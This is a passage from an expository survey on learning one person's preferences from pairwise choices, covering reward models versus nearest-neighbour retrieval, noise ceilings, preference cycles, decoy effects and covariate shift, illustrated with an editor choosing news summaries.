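Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on people whose choices were not used in training. They used PRISM and the Reddit summaries, this time with 40 annotators. They trained the model on half of the people, then adapted it to each of the others using that person's choices from about three conversations on PRISM or 50 pairs on Reddit. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. On Reddit, they also varied how many pairs each person in the training half contributed.

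| Model, tested on new people | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

The last row uses the older pretrained model; with the newer one, the figures are 65.2%, 69.6% and 69.8%. Training on other people's choices raised accuracy by about five points. Adapting to the new person added 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 or 1.3 on Reddit. This small gain isn't due only to the new person's choices, because Meta Reward Modeling also trains differently on everyone else's.

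Accuracy differs widely between people, which the averages don't show. On PRISM, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users was only 37.9%. Some of these users probably have unusual tastes, but each person has so few test conversations that accuracy for others will have been low by chance.

When Cai and colleagues increased the number of examples from each new person, accuracy rose steadily for every method they tested, whereas in-context judging levelled off between four and eight examples in the study by He and colleagues. In the Cai study, methods that feed the examples into a shared network did better with few examples than methods that learn separate parameters for each person. LoRe, which learns separate parameters, needed more examples before it improved noticeably. On PRISM, it scored 63.1% on new users, about a point below the model that ignored who the users were.

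Dong and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated users from PersonalLLM, giving each method 30, 100 or 300 choices from a new user.

| Method | 30 choices | 100 choices | 300 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| The reward model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |

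Group Preference Optimization trains a small network on many users' choices to predict a person's choices from examples of that person's earlier choices. With 100 choices from a new user, it scored 85%, the same as separate reward models trained on each user's full record. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new user's choices made the shared model slightly worse.

This result probably depends on the simulated users, so it may not solve the editor's problem. In the main comparison, the same method never exceeded 59% on the real Reddit annotators and stayed at chance on P-SOUPS.

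### When other people's choices mislead

Learning from other people's choices can reduce accuracy if the program has too little data to tell people apart. Dong and colleagues tested a personalised reward model that learns an embedding for each user and trains on everyone's choices together. On P-SOUPS, where users have opposed tastes, it scored 55% with 1,000 choices, compared with 74% for separate models. With 10,000 choices, it scored 83%, compared with 79% for separate models.

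The personalised model was also less accurate than a separate reward model for one of the eight PersonalLLM users, who disagreed with the majority on two thirds of the pairs. For this user, the personalised model was right 57% of the time and the separate model 71%, but the personalised model was more accurate for six of the other seven. If the editor's taste is unusual, her own three hundred choices may be more useful than thousands from her colleagues.

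*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured the two sources of information separately. In the experiment, a tutoring program can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each of 350 students asks 24 questions, sees two answers to each and picks one. The score measures how close both answers come to the best available for that student. Random pairs score 0, and always showing the best two would score 100.

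On three groups of new students, a program that learned only from the current student's choices scored 30, 27 and 28. One that also learned from earlier students scored 48, 44 and 46. Learning from earlier students helped more as their number grew. The second program's avoidable losses were 14% to 16% lower than the first's over the first quarter of the students, and 27% to 31% lower over the last quarter.

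Puech and colleagues then tried an artificial population in which people had nothing in common. Using what their program learned from the population without any safeguard raised the losses by 13% compared with learning from each person alone. The program avoids this by using this information only while it predicts earlier people's choices better than those people's own choices do. Language models played all the students. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons. One agreed with the simulated student on 74% of them and the other on 73%, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (69.6%).

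Retrieving one similar person is the simplest way to borrow from other users, but the Dong results above give little support for it. Dong and colleagues applied the similar user's reward model unchanged. Ha and colleagues proposed using the nearest person's preferences only as a starting point, which the program corrects as the new user answers questions.

Finding people with similar preferences is also difficult. *Towards Non-Parametric Learning to Rank* (2018) proves that under a common model of preferences, counting the pairs that two people rank differently can pick the wrong neighbours even with unlimited data. Noise can cause such an error. Suppose, for example, that the editor chooses her preferred summary only 70% of the time. A colleague with exactly the same preferences and the same inconsistency will disagree with her on 42% of pairs. A second colleague, who follows his own preferences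 95% of the time but has the opposite preference on a tenth of the pairs, will disagree with her on only about 36%. The program would pick the second colleague, and a longer record would only reinforce the mistake. According to the same paper, searching for similar items usually works better in practice than searching for similar people, which favours retrieval from the editor's own cases.

Grouping people can reduce the number of choices needed from each person if they fall into a few types. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) give each person a score for each item, equal to how often they chose it minus how often they rejected it. For 20 items, this replaces 190 possible comparisons with 20 less noisy scores. Their algorithm groups people with similar scores, then fits one Bradley–Terry model per group. If there are at least as many people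 as items and the groups are equally large, their result implies that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. With only one person's comparisons, the number needed would grow slightly faster than the number of items. But grouping requires many people to have judged the same items, and every article in the editor's log is new.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

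None of these experiments compares voting and fitting with everything else held equal. In the Dong study, for example, the reward models could adjust their weights to each user, while the judge that read the retrieved cases could not. A fair test would give both methods the same rater's cases and the same features, so that both would benefit if those features came from other people's choices.

Researchers should tune the similarity function as carefully as the reward model. If they use held-out choices to tune the penalty on the reward model's weights, they should tune k and the scale of each feature the same way, within the same log. Both methods should answer every question, since retrieval could otherwise raise its accuracy by abstaining. It would also help to include a penalised reward model that uses the same kernel as the vote, because the two would then differ only in how much weight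 they give each case.

A comparison should measure accuracy with records of several lengths, say 10, 30, 100 and 300 choices, and with several random selections of cases at each length. One rater would not be enough, because with 100 held-out choices and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for a single person is four percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains above. Averaging over fifty such raters would reduce it to about 0.6 points.

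### Asking better questions

A program that picks its own questions can need far fewer recorded choices than one that logs whatever comparisons come up. Suppose the editor's ideal length lies somewhere between 100 and 500 words, and she always chooses the summary closer to it. If the program offers her summaries of 250 and 350 words, her choice shows whether the ideal is below or above the midpoint, 300. The program can halve the remaining range with each question, narrowing it to 12.5 words after five. If the midpoints fell at random between 100 and 500 instead, the range would still be about 114 words wide on average after five questions, and reaching an average of 12.5 would take 62.

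Real answers contain mistakes, and here a single one would rule out the true ideal. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving each possible taste a probability and adjusting the probabilities after each answer. They then look for the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty:

information gain = H(z) − E[H(z | answer)].

Here z stands for the rater's taste, H measures uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the possible answers. If the editor is equally likely to prefer brevity or depth, her choice between a briefer option and a deeper one gives one bit of information about her taste. If option A is both briefer and deeper, her choice gives no information, because she would pick A either way. With a noise rate of 10%, the first comparison gives only 0.53 bits, so she would have to make more comparisons like it.

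Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used this idea to find out how simulated users wanted an AI assistant to answer medical, mathematical and other questions. There were 15 criteria, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. The average user cared about only two to four of them, and the program could ask about five. It had learned from other users which preferences tend to occur together, so if someone rejected a conversational tone, for instance, it could ask about formal definitions next.

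Scores ranged from 0, for an answer that ignored the user's preferences, to 100, for one based on all of them. Assuming that everyone had average preferences, without asking any questions, scored between 72 and 82 on the four sets of problems. Asking five well-chosen questions raised this to between 77 and 87. Less than half of that improvement came from choosing the questions well, since five chosen questions worked only about as well as six random ones. Without the learned connections between preferences, the program improved very slowly on the score from assuming average preferences, however many questions it asked.

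Puech and colleagues found even less benefit. Their program sometimes shows a pair that looks slightly worse for the student if learning which one is better should improve later choices. This reduced avoidable losses by 0.5% compared with always showing the two answers that looked best, a difference that was not statistically significant. Improving later choices conflicts with helping the student now, because each question is also a lesson and a student has only 24. The editor's employer faces a similar conflict. He can't choose the day's news, but he can choose which two summaries of an article she sees, and one of them will be published.

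Both studies used simulated users, but those in the study by Bose and colleagues rated criteria on a scale instead of comparing two options. One rating can carry more information than one choice. *Unstructuring User Preferences* (2012) also started from ratings, and fitted a separate kernel-based score for each user. A decision-tree program first turned the user's film ratings into general rules about which kinds of film the user preferred. With a flexible enough kernel, scores fitted to these rules put about 27% of film pairs in the wrong order. Scores fitted to statements about individual films did worse.

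Each of those rules summarised many ratings, which still had to be collected. The users never had to state a rule themselves, but the editor might be able to. If she can say that she always wants the police's denial included, that rule could replace dozens of comparisons, provided her actual choices follow it.

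## What happens when the rater's choices contradict one another?

A record of one person's choices nearly always contains contradictions. The editor may choose the shorter of two summaries on Monday and the longer of an almost identical pair on Thursday. How much this contradiction harms a prediction depends on why she chose differently.

The rater may have misread a summary or pressed the wrong button. The two summaries may have been a near-tie for her, so she could have chosen either. The log may omit something that mattered to her, such as the kind of article, making two sensible choices look contradictory. Or she may have a stable cycle, reliably preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

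| Cause | Nearest-neighbour vote | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Copies it if k = 1, usually outvotes it if k is larger | Averages it with the rest of the record, unless the model is flexible enough to memorise it |
| Near-tie | A single neighbour gives a definite answer where she has none | Gives a probability near 50% if it has learned that the scores are close |
| Omitted context | Mixes cases from both contexts | Averages two opposite preferences |
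| Stable cycle | Repeats every choice in it | Gives all three options the same score |

Asking the editor the same question again helps separate these causes. If she made a slip, she will usually give the other answer. If the options were nearly tied, her answers will keep varying. If the log omits context, she will repeat both original answers, because each was right for its own article. She will also repeat her choices if they form a stable cycle.

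### The cost of random slips

Suppose the editor's noise rate is 15% for every question, her slips are independent, and neighbouring cases all share the same settled preference. If she answers the same question in two sittings, her answers agree when both are right or both are slips. This happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%.

A program that predicts her settled preference correctly with probability a matches her recorded choice with probability

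0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.7a.

The first term covers cases where the program and the editor are both right. The second covers cases where the program is wrong and the editor slips, so they agree by accident.

| Predictor | Matches her settled preference | Matches her recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 85% | 74.5% |
| Majority of three | 93.9% | 80.7% |
| Majority of five | 97.3% | 83.1% |
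| Perfect predictor | 100% | 85% |

Copying the editor's choice from the nearest past example matches her new choices exactly as often as she agrees with herself on a retest, because both compare her choices from two sittings. Using the three nearest examples matches her choices more often, so a predictor's accuracy can exceed her test–retest agreement.

The formula also shows that noise shrinks the differences between methods. If one method is ten points better than another at predicting her settled preference, it will be only seven points better at predicting her recorded choices.

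Cover and Hart's 1967 bound gives the same figure for one neighbour. For two options, its exact form is 2e(1 − e), where e is the error of the best possible predictor. When e is 15%, the bound is 25.5%, which is the error in the first row of the table. The single neighbour's error reaches the bound because the noise rate is the same for every question. If the editor made no slips on half of the questions and slipped on 30% of the rest, the best possible error would still be 15%, but a single neighbour would err only 21% of the time.

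### Calculating the ceiling from repeated questions

In practice, nobody knows the noise rate, but the editor's employer can measure how often her answers agree across two sittings. If that share is a and the noise rate is the same for every question, the highest accuracy that any predictor can expect is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For a = 74.5%, the formula gives the 85% above. But the same agreement could come from an editor who is consistent on 49% of the questions and tosses a coin on the other 51%. Nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time, so her ceiling is 49% + 25.5%, or 74.5%. The true ceiling is always at least a and at most the formula's value.

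If an editor repeats 85% of her answers, the ceiling on a program's accuracy is therefore between 85% and 92%. A program that matches 84% of her choices might be almost as good as possible, or it might have eight points left to gain. Asking her the same questions in more sittings would narrow the range. The ceiling is near 85% if she keeps contradicting herself on the same few questions, and near 92% if her contradictions are scattered over all of them.

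### How a reward model averages slips or memorises them

A slip reverses one of the difference vectors that a linear reward model adds up in its first training step. With a noise rate of 15%, the expected total is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 times the total without slips. The weights are therefore smaller but on average keep their direction, so the model still tends to favour the right summary but gives it a probability closer to 50%.

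The reward model's advantage over a vote among a few neighbours comes from using more cases. If twenty choices bear on a single weight, such as the weight for brevity, slips equal or outnumber genuine answers in about one log in 4,000. Among five neighbours, slips outnumber genuine answers 2.7% of the time. But a vote among twenty neighbours would do just as well if the same settled preference applied to all of them, so the reward model's advantage depends on its formula being right for distant cases.

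Fitting the model fully gives some mistakes more influence, because the choices with the lowest predicted probability have the largest multipliers. Suppose the rater presses the wrong button on an easy pair, where the summary she meant to choose scores 5 points higher than the other. Her mistaken choice gets a multiplier of 0.99, almost the highest possible.

A program can correct for this by building slips into the formula. With a noise rate q, the chance of choosing A becomes

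q + (1 − 2q) σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, an assumption of this form with q = 5%. With q = 15%, the multiplier for the editor's mistake falls from 0.99 to 0.03. However, the program would also ignore a surprising choice she made deliberately.

A very flexible reward model can memorise the slips instead. Each summary in the editor's log appears only once, so a model can reproduce the whole log, including the slips, by scoring every chosen summary 1 and every rejected one 0. A large neural network or a very narrow kernel can come close to this. For a nearly identical question, it then predicts whatever she chose last time, and its accuracy falls towards 74.5%, the accuracy of using a single neighbour. Penalising large weights or stopping training early reduces the problem. If her noise rate is 15%, a model that reproduces far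 more than 85% of her past choices has probably memorised some slips.

Ordinary tests may not reveal unstable labels. In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and that training reward models on the resulting unstable labels did not visibly change the standard measures.

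### How often people contradict themselves

Some of the best measurements of how often people contradict themselves come from moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to recognise the questions. In the larger of their two studies, they kept the answers of 52 people. On average, these people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer.

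These figures are higher than the agreement between two sittings. Someone who gives their usual answer 85% of the time gives the same answer in two sittings only 74.5% of the time. Because people in this study varied a lot in how consistent they were, two sittings on the controversial questions would agree roughly 80% of the time. The measure also overstates the consistency of inconsistent people when there are few repeats. If someone answered a question ten times by tossing a coin, their more frequent answer would make up 62% of the ten on average.

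Pressing the wrong button explains little of this inconsistency, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. When people departed from their usual answer on a controversial question, they took longer to decide (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one question), which suggests that they found the options nearly equal rather than that they were careless. People were also less stable when a Bradley–Terry model of their choices gave the two patients similar scores, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores. This evidence is partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted each person's model to all of their answers, including the repeated ones, so changing an answer would itself have pulled the two scores together.

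Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this by fitting the scores only to questions they had not repeated. They still found that people's answers were less stable when the scores were close. The study covered 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, with 60 comparisons in each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

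Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural version of the Bradley–Terry model on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and fitted models both varied than for people who were stable on both measures. If the first group had a noise rate of 20% and the second 5%, noise alone would produce a gap of 15 points, so a better method might not reduce the observed gap much. Even for the unstable group, the personal model made fewer errors than a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices. The study did not test retrieval, but its records include repeated questions and up to three hundred choices per person, so they would suit a comparison of retrieval with a learned reward model.

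A fitted model can also make a person look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues fitted separate linear models to the same person's answers from different sessions, and the models agreed on 82.7% of all possible comparisons. When they replaced those answers with those of a fixed rule that never contradicted itself, the models still agreed only 89.3% of the time, because sixty choices were too few to determine the weights and the rule was not linear. Most of the apparent inconsistency between sessions would therefore have appeared even with a consistent person.

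*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people judge language-model replies. Participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions. One reply in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten people came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". It is plausible that people are more consistent when their preference is stronger, but with so few judgments the standard error of the difference is about 11 points.

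By the formula above, 68% agreement puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. This range is approximate, because participants could also answer "about the same" on the second occasion, which counted as a disagreement. The study's reward model reached 72.8% on a selection of clear preferences from people outside its training data. For "much better" judgments, the ceiling would lie between 74% and 85%, so the model could be almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

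Scores for single replies may be even less consistent than comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to pairs of prompts and replies that a program measured as very similar. In PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs, and in a second dataset, PluriHarms, on about a third. Some of these differences may be justified, since similar replies can still differ in quality. Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, cite earlier studies in which direct comparisons were about 20% more stable over time than ratings.

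### Cycles that slips can produce

Suppose the editor compares three summaries of one article in pairs and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If the same three questions come up later, a program that copies the single nearest past choice will repeat all three. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives the summaries equal scores, and so a 50% chance of being chosen in each pair. The score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero, so the model can raise one only by lowering at least one other, and the best fit sets all three to zero.

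Which prediction is better depends on whether the cycle reflects her real preferences. If it does, the model has missed three reliable preferences. If she actually ranks the summaries A, B, C and made one mistake, retrieval has copied that mistake. The model has missed her ranking too, but it could learn the ranking from a few comparisons with other summaries.

Slips produce cycles quite often. With a settled order of A, B, C and a noise rate of 15%, there are two ways to get one:

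- She slips only on A against C. The chance is 0.85² × 0.15, or 10.8%.
- She slips on both of the other pairs but not on A against C. The chance is 0.15² × 0.85, or 1.9%.

These add up to 12.75% before rounding, so about 12.8% of all triples would show a cycle even though she has no cyclic preferences. A truly cyclic preference would show up as a cycle 61.8% of the time. If only one triple in a hundred were truly cyclic, fewer than 5% of the observed cycles would be real.

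Asking all three questions again gives much better evidence of whether the cycle is real. The same cycle returns 61% of the time if it is real and 9.5% of the time if slips produced it.

Cycles can also replace repeated questions as a measure of noise. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's consistency with triples they have already judged, so that no question has to be asked twice. When the noise rate is the same everywhere and nobody has cyclic preferences, the share of cycles is exactly half the rate of disagreement between two sittings, 12.75% compared with 25.5%. This measure can't be calculated from the editor's log, because each article has only two summaries. Her employer would have to show her three summaries of some articles, two at a time.

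The same paper gives an example of how a cycle can arise without a mistake or a strange preference. An annotator may judge two of the pairs by grammar and the third by fluency. The omitted context is the criterion used for each pair, and a program that recorded it would find no contradiction.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce stable cycles. He offered students five gambles in which the prize fell in small steps from $5.00 to $4.00, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Many students took the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked almost the same, but took the better odds when choosing between the two extremes, where the difference in chances was obvious. Most of the eight students in the main experiment showed such cycles over twenty repetitions of each pair.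 Tversky had selected them from a larger group because they already tended to choose this way, so his result shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are.

An editor might make similar choices among five summaries, each slightly shorter than the last and missing one more detail. She could prefer the shorter of any two adjacent summaries because losing one detail hardly matters, yet prefer the longest to the shortest because losing four details does matter.

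Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, disputed the usual reading of such evidence. They reconsidered more than twenty studies and argued that many of the results were consistent with people whose preferences are transitive at every moment but vary over time. Suppose the editor ranks the summaries A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She then chooses A over B on two thirds of days, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking on each day is transitive.

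Such a mixture of transitive orders can explain a cycle only if the percentages for its three choices add up to at most 200%, because any single order can agree with at most two of the three. Two thirds in each pair is exactly at this limit. If she made each choice in the cycle 85% of the time, the total would be 255%, which no such mixture could produce. Testing this requires many repetitions of each pair, since chance alone can push the observed total over 200%.

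The dispute matters less for predicting her next choice than for psychology. In the example with three daily orders, always predicting the majority choice for each pair is right 67% of the time. Ranking the summaries by a score is right at most 56% of the time, because any ranking must go against the majority choice on at least one of the three pairs. A program could do better than either if her order that day could be inferred from the log.

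### Models that allow cycles

Retrieval can represent cycles if it compares pairs directly, and so can the kernel by Chau and colleagues. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a fitted model that can do so as well. It gives each option a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, option A has two numbers, (a₁, a₂), and option B has (b₁, b₂). The lead of A over B is

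a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the logistic function turns this into a probability as usual. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should.

This produces a cycle if, for example, the three options are arrows of equal length from a common centre, 120° apart. The lead of one option over another depends on the angle from one arrow to the other. That angle is the same from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, so each option beats the next by the same amount. If the arrows have a length of √2, each option beats the next with a probability of about 85%. If the second number is 1 for every option, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

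This model can represent cycles, and like an ordinary reward model, it processes each option only once. A classifier that reads two summaries together can also represent cycles, but it would have to process every pair.

On four datasets the researchers built to contain cycles, this model predicted 100% of choices correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. This confirms that the model can learn a cycle, but the researchers created these cycles artificially by ranking chatbot replies by different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, in different comparisons. The model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, by 7.4 points with a small language model and 1.3 points with a larger one. Those gains don't show that people's preferences are cyclic, since a longer list of numbers could help in other ways.

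Allowing cycles also creates a practical problem. If the editor's employer wants the program to select the best of three summaries and each one loses to another, the model cannot pick one without a further rule.

### Effects of the options shown

A person's choice between two options can also change when a third is added. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. The third option is the same London trip without the coffee. Hardly anyone wants this decoy, but it makes the London trip with coffee look better, and 40% of people now choose the London trip with coffee.

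The Plackett–Luce model can't reproduce this. Under the model, adding an option can only lower the chances of the others, so London with coffee could never rise above 30%. De Peuter and colleagues point out that the decoy's effect violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, which many such models require.

If the editor sometimes sees two summaries and sometimes three, her log could contain opposite choices between the same two summaries. Retrieval can handle this only if each stored case records everything that was on the screen and the log contains enough similar screens. A reward model needs a formula that lets the other options on the screen affect her preference between the two.

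De Peuter and colleagues build such a formula by assuming that people have stable preferences but perceive them imperfectly. A person has a rough sense of how good each option is and also compares the options feature by feature, with occasional mistakes. The decoy is clearly worse than one of the options, so comparing the two gives the person more evidence in that option's favour. Computing the exact probabilities would take too long, so a neural network approximates them.

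They tested several models by fitting each one separately to every person's 530 to 1,060 choices among three rental properties. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Their best model's total was about 4% lower than Bradley–Terry's. When fitted to only 25 questions per person, selected to be informative, it also predicted the remaining choices better than Bradley–Terry. The experiment was designed to cover the whole range of such effects, so the advantage would probably be smaller in an ordinary log of choices. A simpler model, which shifts the weights according to the average features of the options shown, did best on choices among six cars.

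The approach also helped with pairwise choices. In a study of voting districts, people chose the more compact of two districts, and other participants ranked larger sets. Scores inferred with Bradley–Terry correlated at only 0.16 with those rankings, compared with 0.62 for one version of the new model. The scores were shared across everyone, so the result doesn't show how much predictions of one person's choices would improve.

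### Comparing the remedies

Raising k is the easiest remedy because it needs no new answers. In the example, going from one neighbour to five recovers 8.6 of the 10.5 points lost to slips. This works only as long as the additional neighbours reflect the editor's settled preference, so it doesn't help if her choices conflict because the log doesn't record the kind of article.

Her employer could also repeat questions. If the editor answers a question three times and the program keeps the majority answer, the noise rate for that question falls from 15% to 6.1%. But three different neighbours that share her preference give the same improvement and cover more kinds of summary. Asking every question three times would make three hundred answers cover only a hundred cases. It is better to repeat a small sample to estimate the ceiling and find out whether the contradictions come from slips or from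 omitted context. Thirty repeats would measure an agreement of 74.5% with a standard error of about eight points, and a hundred repeats would reduce this to about four. The program should wait some days before repeating a question and swap the positions of the summaries, or she may remember her earlier answer.

Offering a neutral answer helps with near-ties, because the rater no longer has to choose arbitrarily. But people differ consistently in how readily they use it. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Another option is to ask the rater how strong each preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this and then kept only the "much better" judgments, which left 291 of 673 preferences. Losing that share of a short log would leave little data. If the retest figures are right and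 errors are evenly spread, a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one, so giving it less weight would lose less information than discarding it.

Of these remedies, only asking the editor to resolve a conflict can reveal information missing from the log. The program could show her two similar cases in which she made opposite choices and ask what made the difference. Her answer might name a missing feature, such as the police's denial. Keswani and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that choices alone often can't show why a person changed their answer, so a program also needs the person's reasons. They suggest pointing out inconsistencies to some people, though they didn't test this.

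Her explanation may be a rationalisation, however, especially if she doesn't notice that one of the recorded choices was a slip. It would be safer to ask her both questions again before showing her the earlier answers. If the contradiction disappears, it was probably a slip and needs no explanation. If she gives the same two answers again, it is worth asking her why they differ. A third answer to a single question is much less informative. When the first two answers to that question conflict, they cancel out, and the third is right 85% of the time, the same as if she had been asked only once.

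## What happens when the choices were recorded under changing conditions?

Some contradictions in a record depend on when the choices were made. Suppose the editor nearly always picks the shorter summary until the end of May and the longer one from June onwards. Random mistakes would be spread throughout the record, so something must have changed in June.

She may be getting different questions. If the site started covering more science in June, she sees more technical articles, and she has always wanted depth on those. She would still answer any old question as before. Or new conditions may have changed her answers, perhaps because her boss asked for fuller summaries or a new screen layout made them easier to read. She would then answer an old question differently, but only while those conditions last. Finally, her taste may have changed, so that she now finds brief summaries thin.

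| What changed | Retrieval without correction | Reward model without correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | Relies on cases that are less similar | Applies its formula to questions it may not fit | Reweighting, better features or new answers |
| The conditions | Mixes cases from both conditions | Averages the two sets of answers | Conditions in the similarity function or the reward's features |
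| The taste | Lets old cases outvote new ones | Averages the old taste and the new | Recency weights, deletion, or refitting on recent cases |

### When the questions change

Under the first change, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, the mix of questions differs but the chance of each answer to a given question stays the same. Retrieval works well here if the log contains enough cases like the new questions, because it uses only those cases.

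A reward model is fitted to all the recorded choices at once, so if its formula is wrong, a change in the mix of cases can make it less accurate. The earlier model without context terms, fitted to a log that was 75% news, predicted the briefer summary for every article. If news now makes up 25% of the articles, that model is right only on those articles, a quarter of the time.

Reweighting can correct some of this. The program weights each case by its type's current share of questions divided by that type's share in the log. News cases get a weight of 25/75, or ⅓, and technical cases get 75/25, or 3. The refitted model predicts the deeper summary for every article and is right 75% of the time. With context terms, the model would be right every time and wouldn't need the weights.

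Unequal weights also waste data. If wᵢ is the weight of case i, the *effective number of cases* is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average of the same precision. For a log of three hundred choices with these weights, it is 129. If the log had no technical cases, no weighting could make up for their absence.

### How far an old record carries over

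Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, worked out how much old cases are worth to nearest-neighbour voting when the questions change. They compare how common old and new questions are within a small distance r of a new question. If distances run from 0 to 1, the *transfer exponent* γ is the smallest number for which

share of old questions within r ≥ C · r^γ · (share of new questions within r)

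holds around practically every new question, for some fixed C. When γ is 0, old questions are reasonably common near every new one. When γ is large, they become rarer and rarer the closer the program looks.

As the section on short records showed, nearest-neighbour voting with d features needs about 1/ε^(d+2) new cases to estimate the editor's chance of choosing A to within ε. Only a share of about ε^d of them is close enough to count. For old cases the share can be as low as ε^(d+γ), which raises the number to 1/ε^(d+2+γ). It follows that n old cases are worth about

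n^((d+2)/(d+2+γ))

new ones. The table applies this to three hundred old cases with two features. It leaves out constant factors, so only the comparison between rows means much.

| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent number of new cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 96 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 4 | 17 |
| Infinite | 1 |

Kpotufe and Martinet prove that nearest-neighbour voting achieves this rate with a suitable k. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate if it relies only on the assumption that similar questions have similar answers, even if it is given the exact past and present frequency of every question. A reward model can do better only under the further assumption that its formula also holds where the log has few cases.

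The exponent γ depends on the direction of the change. Suppose the old summaries varied in length and depth, and the site then fixes the length at 150 words. New pairs differ only in depth, so the number of dimensions falls from two to one and γ = 2 − 1 = 1. With d = 1, 300 old cases are worth about 72 new ones. If the site had instead started with a fixed length and then dropped the rule, γ would be infinite. A log in which every summary has 150 words contains almost no information about how the editor chooses between 100 words and 300. A linear reward model would fail here too, because it couldn't estimate a weight for length.

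New answers become valuable once they outnumber the new answers that the old record is equivalent to. For γ = 4 in the table, a few dozen would already help considerably. Nobody knows γ in practice, so Kpotufe and Martinet adapt an earlier method for deciding which new questions to ask. Roughly, the program asks a new question only if fewer than k of its 2k nearest questions already have answers. If the old record covers the new questions well enough, the program will probably ask nothing.

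All this assumes that the answers haven't changed. If they have, Kpotufe and Martinet's error bound has an extra term for the difference between old and new answers. Adding more cases recorded under the old conditions wouldn't remove that term.

### When the topic changes the answers

Whether something counts as a question or a condition depends on what the program records. In the six-case example, the editor's choices contradicted each other until the program took the kind of article into account.

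*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) tested a method for tastes that vary by topic. The method describes preferences with 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "humor". For each recorded comparison, it looks for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most increase a language model's probability of writing the chosen reply rather than the rejected one. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar recorded prompt and reuses its three attributes. It then predicts that the person will choose the reply the language model favours.

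The program retrieved only two different recorded prompts across one user's ten test prompts. One came with "formal", "concise" and "principled", the other with "concise", "emotion" and "base". A single description of the user's preferences would have fitted some of the test prompts badly.

Yu and colleagues used the Reddit summaries to compare retrieval with a version that applied one set of attributes to all of a user's prompts, the set that scored highest on the training data. The figures show how often the attributes increased the language model's preference for the summary the person had chosen.

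| Language model | Attributes from the most similar prompt | One set for all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 54.2% |

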